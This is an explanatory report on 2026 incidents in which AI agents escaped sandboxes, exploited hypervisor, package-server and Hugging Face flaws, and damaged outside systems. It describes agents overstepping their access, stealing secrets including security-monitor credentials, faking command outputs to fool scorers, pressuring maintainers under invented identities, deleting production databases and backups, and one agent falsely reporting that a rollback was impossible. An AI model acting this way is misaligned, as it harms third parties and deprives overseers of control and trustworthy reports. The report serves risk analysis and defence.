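AI models have been finding hypervisor flaws since at least spring 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the source code of widely used programs and asked it to find security flaws. One program was a virtual machine monitor, the software that manages a VM and imitates its devices. Its developers had used a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, but software that works directly with hardware has to bypass some of those protections, and Mythos Preview found a mistake in code that bypassed them.

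The flaw let a malicious VM write to the memory of the monitor's process on the host. Anthropic says an attacker could easily use it for a denial-of-service attack on the host, and might conceivably use it as part of a longer attack. But Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit, so the model did not escape. Anthropic did not name the product, and the flaw was still unpatched when Anthropic published its account in April. It may or may not be the similar flaw in Firecracker that AWS disclosed the same month.

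The fact that a flaw hasn't been exploited is less reassuring than it used to be, because models have quickly become better at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues also tested whether models could exploit already fixed flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

By August an agent had escaped from a VM. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher at the security company told OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a KVM/QEMU VM on the researcher's own computer and read a file. After that, the researcher wrote hardly any prompts and mainly had to restart the computer whenever the agent froze it.

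The researcher counts three escapes, but in the first, the exploit the agent had written for Januscape only locked up the host. After the researcher installed the latest updates for that version of Linux, the agent got out by combining two flaws in a small library that connects VMs to a network. The library's developers had already fixed both flaws, but one fix had not reached the researcher's Linux distribution and nobody had labelled the other as a security problem.

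For the third attempt, the researcher rebuilt QEMU and the library from their newest code and removed features the VM did not need. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch, abandoned several approaches and eventually escaped by combining four flaws in KVM, QEMU and the library. Three of the flaws were unknown when the agent found them. By the time of the August post, Linux developers had fixed both KVM flaws in their main code. The researcher had reported the other two, which were still unpatched.

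Escaping the VM would have been harder on a commercial cloud. The researcher used an older Linux release on a personal machine and had turned off its protections against processor leaks, although the agent couldn't exploit those leaks reliably. The agent ran outside the VM, with remote access to it, so a crash did not end the attempt. On a commercial cloud, an attacker who repeatedly froze hosts would lose the session each time and probably attract attention. The agent failed to escape from AWS's Firecracker, although it locked up the host through Linux flaws that developers had already fixed. The researcher thought the agent might have escaped with more time.

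Both escapes exploited flaws whose fixes were already in public code but had not yet been shipped by the researcher's Linux distribution. Agents can therefore already exploit the delay between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines.

Abdollahi and colleagues cite this experiment to support their statement that agents have escaped from VMs. The statement is correct, but the evidence is narrow. A person instructed the agent to escape, and the VM was a standard one on a developer's computer. The paper also lists the hypervisors beneath Firecracker among insufficient mechanisms, but Firecracker was the only system in the experiment that the agent did not escape.

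According to OpenAI's report on its July incident, an agent gained full control of the VM beneath its test sandbox on 9 July, and a second agent did the same that night. Ten days later, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to get from a container to the machine beneath it. None of these agents is known to have broken through a hypervisor to a physical host. Published benchmarks also show that agents can escape from containers when the software is flawed or badly configured.

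It is therefore reasonable to assume that the best models can escape from an ordinary VM if they are told to, have enough time and are allowed to crash the host. But no published test shows an agent escaping from a large cloud provider's production hypervisor.

### What makes an agent try

A criminal who wants an agent to attack a hypervisor first has to get it to cooperate. OpenAI reports that on its set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, someone who can try many prompts needs only one to work.

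Agents can also attack systems without being asked, and the July incident led OpenAI to measure how often this happens. OpenAI runs models on ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks them to write working exploits, and counts how often they try to compromise infrastructure outside the task. It found that these attempts can become more than 100 times less frequent when a model runs with the instructions and supporting software used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and its report describes the setup as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The result also doesn't show how often the attempts still happen, since a fall from 50% to 0.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both 100-fold.

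If the ratio holds up, a model's tendency to attack depends heavily on what surrounds it, such as its instructions. This is encouraging because companies can change instructions much faster than they can retrain a model. But a hospital that builds an agent on the bare model through a cloud provider's platform would have to write its own instructions, and it could not assume that they would work as well as OpenAI's.

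Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem, because agents that could do their work honestly had little reason to look for another way. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model. When OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

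Misconduct also tended to increase with longer reasoning. Longer reasoning may make a model more willing to break rules, or it may just give a stuck model more time to find the server. Either way, limiting how long an agent can work should reduce the risk, though it would make the agent somewhat less useful on hard problems.

Ordinary work contains impossible tasks too. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but could not open them because it had no internet access. To get online, it tried to break into the server that supplied its software packages. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. A hospital's agent could easily encounter similar problems, such as a referral letter with a broken link or a folder that somebody forgot to share. Giving the agent an easy way to report that it is stuck, and counting that as an acceptable result,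 might prevent more trouble than adding another network rule.

Training can make agents more likely to break out if it rewards them for getting around obstacles. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed infrastructure during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the July incident. The probing had sometimes helped an agent finish its task, so training reinforced it.

Newer models seem to behave better, though how much better varies between tests. Anthropic recreated parts of its own and other companies' incidents as tests, including a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of that exercise, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. The company is unsure how worrying the 30% is, because the newer models did harm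 only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

OpenAI ran a comparable test, giving models impossible tasks with neighbouring servers within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol probed the servers 56% of the time, and Astra never did. However, Gooding reports that in independent tests Astra exceeded the limits of its tasks and attempted attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. Gooding was writing for Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a model that never probed servers in its developer's own test will behave as well elsewhere.

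### Telling a model that the target is real

Models that attack real systems often write that they believe they are in a simulation. If this belief fully explained the attacks, a provider could prevent many of them by telling agents plainly that they share infrastructure with real customers.

AISI tested this idea after Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project during an AISI evaluation in July 2026. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published that October, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When asked about the attack separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful, so it could recognise the harm but did not act accordingly.

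Anthropic found much the same when it reran Mythos 5 from various points in an earlier incident and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

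Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Telling an agent exactly what it may access could therefore be more useful than a general warning that its surroundings are real. But the experiments with Mythos 5 show why a hospital should not depend on either.

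### Rare behaviour across millions of sessions

Anthropic says that failures by its own agents have become less likely, but that the damage one could do keeps growing. The number of sessions also matters for a cloud provider, because behaviour too rare for a developer to see in testing may happen every week in a large enough service.

Anthropic's searches of its records give a rough idea of how rare serious misconduct is, though the rate depends on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In August it found a fourth incident, involving a single run, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found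 the same four incidents and no others as serious, for a total of seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

Neither figure measures how often agents escape from sandboxes. In all four incidents, a configuration mistake had left internet access open, and the models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no such opportunity. Customers' agents have different tasks and different access, so their rate could be higher or lower than either figure.

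A simple calculation can still show how the parts of the risk fit together:

*expected escapes = number of sessions × chance that a session attempts an escape × chance that an attempt succeeds*

Suppose a provider runs 10 million agent sessions a month. The rates in this table are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured them.

| Illustrative case | Sessions that attempt an escape | Attempts that succeed | Attempts a month | Expected escapes a month | Chance of at least one escape that month |
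|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Better-behaved agents | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Better-behaved agents, unpatched flaw | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | 63% |

In the first case, 99.99% of sessions never attempt an escape and 99.9% of attempts fail, yet the provider should expect about one escape a month. In the second case, attempts are 100 times rarer, which is roughly the improvement OpenAI reported from its production setup. The chance of an escape falls to 1% a month, or about 11% over a year. In the third case, a new hypervisor flaw makes each attempt 100 times as likely to succeed, which cancels the improvement in behaviour until the provider installs a patch.

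An escape might not reach a hospital's systems. If one in 20 hosts also ran a critical service and escapes happened on hosts at random, the provider in the first case would expect an agent to reach such a host about once every 20 months.

The table treats attempts as independent, although copies of one model may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, all 1,000 attempts might fail in 999 months out of 1,000 and all succeed in the remaining one. The average would still be one escape a month, but the provider would have nearly a 90% chance of going ten years without any. It could learn very little from those ten years about how large the eventual disaster would be.

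Developers cannot easily test for rates this low. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent test runs, developers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that upper limit, 10 million sessions a month would include about 30,000 attempts. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean runs. The runs would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way when it suspected a test. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less in its replays but also said more often that they were being tested, so some of their improvement may not carry over to real work.

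Providers could learn more by counting attempts. In the first case there are a thousand attempts for every escape, so a provider that detected a tenth of them would have about a hundred warnings a month. It could see whether a new model tried more often than the last one and which kinds of task led to attempts. Monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning would miss some attempts, though. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A provider would do better to count agents' actions, such as causing repeated crashes or connecting to addresses they have no reason to contact.

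## How far agents got after leaving their sandboxes

The harm from an escape depends largely on what the agent can reach afterwards. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, broke into Hugging Face and then took over part of OpenAI's research network. The incident is much more useful for learning which barriers stopped capable agents and which didn't than for estimating how often customers' agents would do the same, because OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test.

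### Out through the package server

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, and the agents involved had no direct connection to the internet. They often needed to install software, so OpenAI let the containers connect to its own Artifactory server. Artifactory is a JFrog program that stores software packages and fetches missing ones from outside, so the server could reach both the agents and the internet.

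Agents first wrote files to the server in April, and by 26 May they were using a flaw in it to reach outside websites. On 26 June they exploited another previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control. After heavy traffic from agents made the server unavailable in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, revoked the credential that many workloads shared and blocked the vulnerable functions. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours later, an agent had again reached a public website.

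No agent gained full control (root access) of the VM beneath the sandbox until 9 July, when two did. The second then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got online only by going through the package server. Root access was not necessary, since other agents had reached the internet the day before. A stronger VM boundary would not have closed the route through the package server.

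JFrog has since released fixes. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15, which credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Organisations that run their own copy of Artifactory have to install the update themselves.

One of the flaws, CVE-2026-66384, endangered other workloads on the same network. It let agents store their own container image on the package server under the name of a trusted one, so a workload that pulled the trusted image might have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. But many companies have similar servers, and a hospital that lets an agent write to one could expose every system that installs software from it.

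### From one worker to several clusters

The agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material about their tests. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and reached a slightly different conclusion, that many agents already knew their tasks were impossible and mainly wanted clues about how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

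On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset. Agents could use these to upload datasets as ordinary users do. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), two weaknesses in its processing software let a malicious dataset run code on one of the company's production machines. Hugging Face has fixed both.

The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face worker, a program that processes datasets, at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and gained root access to at least one of the machines running them. There they found credentials for the company's clusters, groups of machines that run containers managed by Kubernetes software. In under 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters.

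The agents' access varied by cluster. In one, they could see everything an administrator could, but had read-only access to the inventory. In two others, they created new containers, at least one of which could access its host machine's entire disk. They also collected credentials from workers in four public-cloud regions, joined the company's private network and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets, and found its published software clean.

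Some barriers stopped agents from going further. One agent obtained a worker machine's temporary credentials, but these allowed it to read only that machine's own records, not to search more widely or access stored secrets. Agents also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached a release.

The agents did all this without breaching any cloud company's hypervisor. Hugging Face rented the machines, and the credentials stored on them gave access to its other systems. A cloud identity service cannot easily distinguish an intruder using a stolen credential from its owner, so the intruder can reach whatever the credential's permissions allow, in every region the customer uses.

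Working in large numbers also helped the agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent found the exposed credentials and, a day later, worked out how to get data out of the servers. A second repeated the method and posted it for the others, and a third ran commands on the servers. Hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. The investigators warn that their account may contain errors, because they had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts.

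The attack slackened on the morning of 12 July, when many of the runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. The remaining agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. Much of the slowdown was due to tests finishing on schedule, so agents with larger budgets might have kept going for days.

### OpenAI's own cluster

On 13 July, agents stole a key from the package server and could then use it to create administrator credentials at any time. They left a copy of the key, with the code for using it, in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. Six days later, during a separate test, agents built on a different unreleased model found both and used them to regain control. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this unless OpenAI had also replaced the key.

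The agents moved from the server into a Kubernetes cluster that OpenAI rents as a managed service, and gained administrator control of it. They also obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud identity system and for the service that stores OpenAI's secrets, such as passwords and keys. They listed and read 956 of these secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Intruders might be able to use those credentials to keep the tool from detecting them.

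The agents then created public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines. This potentially exposed a small part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The cloud's control plane carried out the agents' requests because they came with valid credentials. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that the agents reached the cloud company's own systems or its other customers.

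Agents escaped a container that day through CVE-2026-53362, a Linux flaw that was still present in the machine's kernel. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had taken over and began rebuilding the cluster.

OpenAI says none of this affected customers' data or its products. Wijk and colleagues cannot confirm that, because their investigation stopped at 13 July and left out the compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The account of 19 July so far rests on OpenAI alone, though it includes too much embarrassing detail to read like an attempt to play the incident down.

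### Three missed chances to stop it

The agents were fast, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders let the test continue |
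| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and rebuilt the server |
| 7–9 July | Got back onto the internet and took control of a VM | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded, by its own account early in the week of 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Left working credentials in place at OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
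| 19 July | Took over a cluster and read 956 secrets | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | Lost their access as responders removed accounts and repositories | OpenAI blocked new tests, connected the two incidents and told the public |

The first warning came about 46 days before Hugging Face's servers began disclosing data on 11 July, the second 14 days before and the third six days before. OpenAI did not start shutting the tests down until 22 days after the second warning. By then its agents had been able to reach the internet through the rebuilt server for almost 12 days.

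The June alert is the most troubling of the three. Responders traced it to the right test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop. In July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have called in its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff misjudged the June activity even though monitoring had detected it.

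On 19 July staff began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert from OpenAI's monitoring tool. The agents read the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, broke out of a container a little over an hour later and then created a new administrator account, which lasted for about eight hours. Much of the recorded damage to OpenAI's cluster therefore happened after the alert. Full shutdown took until at least 29 July, ten days after the alert, when OpenAI found and stopped one more copy from the same family of models.

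Hugging Face did better with less information. It discovered the intrusion with AI software that sorts security signals, and it published an account five days after the first break-in. At first, its staff could not use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, because the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A hospital that expects to investigate an attack by agents should find out in advance which models it can use. Hugging Face has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

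For some time, neither company knew that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. It found evidence of its own role on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nine days after the break-in began. During that time, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. Anyone attacked by an agent may have to defend themselves without help from the agent's operator, who may not know there is a problem.

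Investigators may also have trouble trusting the records. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, about 7%, contained faked results, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The agents had first hacked out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. All the faked results that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, intended to help fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, which is hard to reconcile with these findings. A cloud provider would be wise to keep its records of an agent's actions where the agent cannot reach them.

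### A customer's container on Modal

On 9 July, OpenAI's agents took over a customer's container at Modal Labs, a New York cloud company that rents out computing for AI work and sandboxes. This was the closest the incident came to testing the barrier between a cloud company's tenants.

A Modal customer had put a hacking benchmark online without requiring a login. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) quotes Modal as saying that anyone on the internet could run code in the customer's sandboxes. The agents did not need a flaw in Modal's software to get in. They then exploited the customer's application to gain root access inside its container, and used the container to reach other websites and attack Hugging Face.

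Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the company's "platform or isolation were not compromised in any way". OpenAI agrees that the agents stayed within the customer's container. They first ran code there on the morning of 9 July and were still using it late on 12 July. They are among the most capable hacking agents yet reported and had full control of the container for more than three and a half days, but nobody has reported that they reached another tenant.

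That counts in favour of the ordinary-tenant view. The container belonged to a customer who had made a serious mistake, and the damage on Modal appears to have stopped at that customer. The evidence would be stronger if the agents had tried to break Modal's isolation and failed. There is no report that they tried, and they had little reason to, since they already had the internet-connected computer they needed. The assurance also comes from Modal, which has an interest in giving it and is probably the only company with the records to check it.

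OpenAI says its agents got into four accounts at four outside services. At one of these, which it calls Organization 1, they used a customer's publicly exposed credential to store files and stolen data. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had affected the service beyond that customer's account, or that activity elsewhere approached the scale of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Did anyone cross between tenants?

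No agent is reported to have crossed the barrier between one cloud customer's virtual machines and another's. At OpenAI the agents moved through machines and accounts that OpenAI controlled, and at Modal they stayed inside one customer's container.

Hugging Face is a more complicated case because it has tenants of its own. Thousands of people and companies keep private datasets there and rely on Hugging Face to keep their data separate. The agents signed in with some users' credentials, uploaded malicious files to a service that processes data for all users, and obtained credentials that gave them access to other people's private data. One agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, and others read or copied rows from private datasets.

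Agents did cross a barrier between customers, but that barrier was in an application, so the private data would have leaked even if the cloud companies' hypervisors had been perfect. Hospitals depend on many suppliers that work like Hugging Face, such as companies that process scans or insurance claims for hundreds of clients on the same system. A hospital might learn more from asking such a supplier how it handles malicious uploads than from asking which hypervisor its cloud company uses.

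### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests, where it discovered its models' break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests built by Anthropic's partner Irregular, in which each model had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open, so the models did not have to defeat a sandbox to get out.

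In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the target, so in four runs it attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model also downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. This is one of the few cases in which an agent destroyed an outside organisation's data as well as reading it.

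Claude Mythos 5 harmed a company that it had no information about when it published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public collection from which most people install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The company's scanner handled dangerous code on a machine that also held credentials for other systems. The package sent back the scanner's credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

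An unreleased research model searched about 9,000 possible targets before breaking into one company's web application with well-known methods. It stopped when it identified the application as belonging to a real company with no connection to the exercise. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck.

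The fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding no way to abandon its task. The lack of an acceptable way to give up seems to have made matters worse, as with OpenAI's impossible tasks.

None of the organisations is known to have noticed the break-ins, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected them on their own. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, at least 12 weeks before Anthropic discovered it on 24 July. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and began notifying the organisations four days later.

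In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later decided that the models had also reasoned in a biased and reckless way, but it still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

When its own tests went wrong in late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

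The agents targeted people as well as software. One tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

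A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public, suspicious of a file, opened it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems, so the incident does not show whether the sandbox would have held.

The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July. About three days later, on the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself and detected the traffic with its general security tools. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

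Another case involving OpenAI became public in September. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. On 26 May they began making some edits under a name that closely imitated an administrator's. The public learned of this more than three months later, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for much of that time. The wiki's owners might have found the problem sooner if they had been monitoring the site, but abandoned websites rarely have anyone monitoring them.

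Moody counts the AISI case among the incidents in which agents evaded their sandboxes, but AISI's account contradicts this. Whether an agent escaped or was given internet access matters to a cloud provider, because better isolation cannot contain an agent that someone deliberately connected.

### The routes into other organisations

In each of these cases, the agent reached outsiders over the internet. The cases differed in how the agent got online and what it found when it reached them.

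| Organisation or person affected | How the agent got online | How it got in, or tried to |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Flaws in OpenAI's package server | Exposed user credentials, then flaws in a shared data-processing service |
| Modal's customer | Flaws in OpenAI's package server | An application that required no login |
| Organization 1's customer | Flaws in OpenAI's package server | An exposed credential |
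| Company with the fictional target's name | A connection left open by mistake | Weaknesses in its internet-facing systems |
| Security company | A connection left open by mistake | A malicious public package, then a stolen credential |
| Company found by searching | A connection left open by mistake | Credentials on an exposed web page and a common software flaw |
| Open-source maintainers | A connection left open deliberately | Malicious code and false identities |

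Most of the break-ins involved exposed or stolen credentials. At Hugging Face and the security company, these credentials turned a limited break-in into a much larger one. Agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server and in Hugging Face's systems, but Anthropic's models got into three organisations using only basic methods. A hospital with a weak password on a public server would have been at risk from much less capable agents than those in OpenAI's tests.

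No agent used shared hardware to reach these organisations, so renting a private host would not have protected any of them. Computers on an organisation's own premises would have been just as exposed if they had the same weaknesses and an internet connection.

The cases do not show that the barriers between cloud tenants would withstand a determined attempt. Agents looking for test answers had no reason to attack other tenants on their host, and they kept finding easier ways to get the answers. All these agents were being trained or tested by AI developers and a government institute, which could search the agents' records afterwards and chose to publish what they found. A criminal who sent an agent to attack a particular hospital would not search the records or publish findings, and the hospital might never learn which route the agent had taken.

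## Damage done by agents using permissions they were given

OpenAI's agents had to find or steal credentials before they could get into Hugging Face. Most agents that companies use already have credentials, since an agent that can't log in to anything is of little use. If one of them has permission to delete a database, it can do so without bypassing any access controls.

Agents seem to cause damage more often by using permissions they were given than by escaping containment. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents and checked them against the most detailed sources they could find. In 72 of the cases they verified, an agent's own choice had caused real harm, and 62 of these involved no attacker. Ten of the 72 were containment breaches and 32 were data losses. Most often, the agent acted on the wrong target, such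 as a live database it mistook for a test copy, or took a drastic step that a company would normally require someone to confirm.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour AWS outage the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer.

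Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It traced the problem to a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". Amazon now requires a second engineer to review access to live systems.

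The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper's sources mentioned an internal review of an outage in AWS's cost-management features, so both sides are probably describing the same event. Amazon called the event brief without saying how long it lasted, and its statement did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The role may well have had too many permissions, and Kiro may then have used them badly. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the incident and ran a current OpenAI model through it 30 times, and the model never deleted the environment. This result doesn't rule out a fault in Kiro, because the researchers had to guess at most of what led up to the deletion, which the public reports leave out.

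The argument resumed in March over four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's retail website (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Fortune (2026) reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting the note was for. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) mocks these rebuttals as a shift from "informing" to "coping". In the case Roytburg describes, an agent had passed on inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki. An agent that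 only gives advice can still cause an outage if the engineer who follows the advice has broad permissions.

### Replit's agent and the shared database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission, but the agent had credentials for the production database and deleted it. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on overeager coding agents, includes a summary of the incident in its references that lists the loss as 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records.

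The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state. In a post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin said the rollback had worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss might have become permanent. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable". According to Fortune (2025), Replit then began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

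Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database caused the loss. In their reconstruction, the agent had to fix a bug, and running the usual tests afterwards wiped the production records because the tests used the live database. Five current models destroyed the records in about half of the sessions. When the researchers changed only the database that the tests used, the records survived all 15 sessions. Replit's first remedy was therefore probably the most important. It works even if the agent ignores its instructions, as Replit's agent had.

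### Losses in 2026

Similar losses continued in 2026. Claude Code ran a command that deletes cloud resources and removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. The owner reported a lasting 10% increase in the AWS bill as a result. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, could send tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet and mistakenly sent a stranger about $441,000 worth. Such transfers are normally irreversible, so a spending limit would have been more useful than a recovery plan.

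In April, a Cursor coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and says that the agent had found a key in the company's code. Nobody had given the agent that key for its task, but the key was valid and was in files the agent could read. The agent also deleted the backups. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to a Russian trade press report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data.

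In finance, customers themselves have granted much of the access that agents use. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that large US banks found agents they had never vetted working inside customers' online accounts. Many customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. Some agents appeared to go beyond what the customer had asked, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). A bank password usually lets its holder move money as well as check a balance, so a customer who wants help with a budget may give the agent far more access than it needs.

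Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), discusses an assistant that somebody had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked them further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not reverse the removal. If an agent did the same to a patient on a hospital's waiting list for surgery, the patient might not find out for months.

### Why isolation does not stop a valid request

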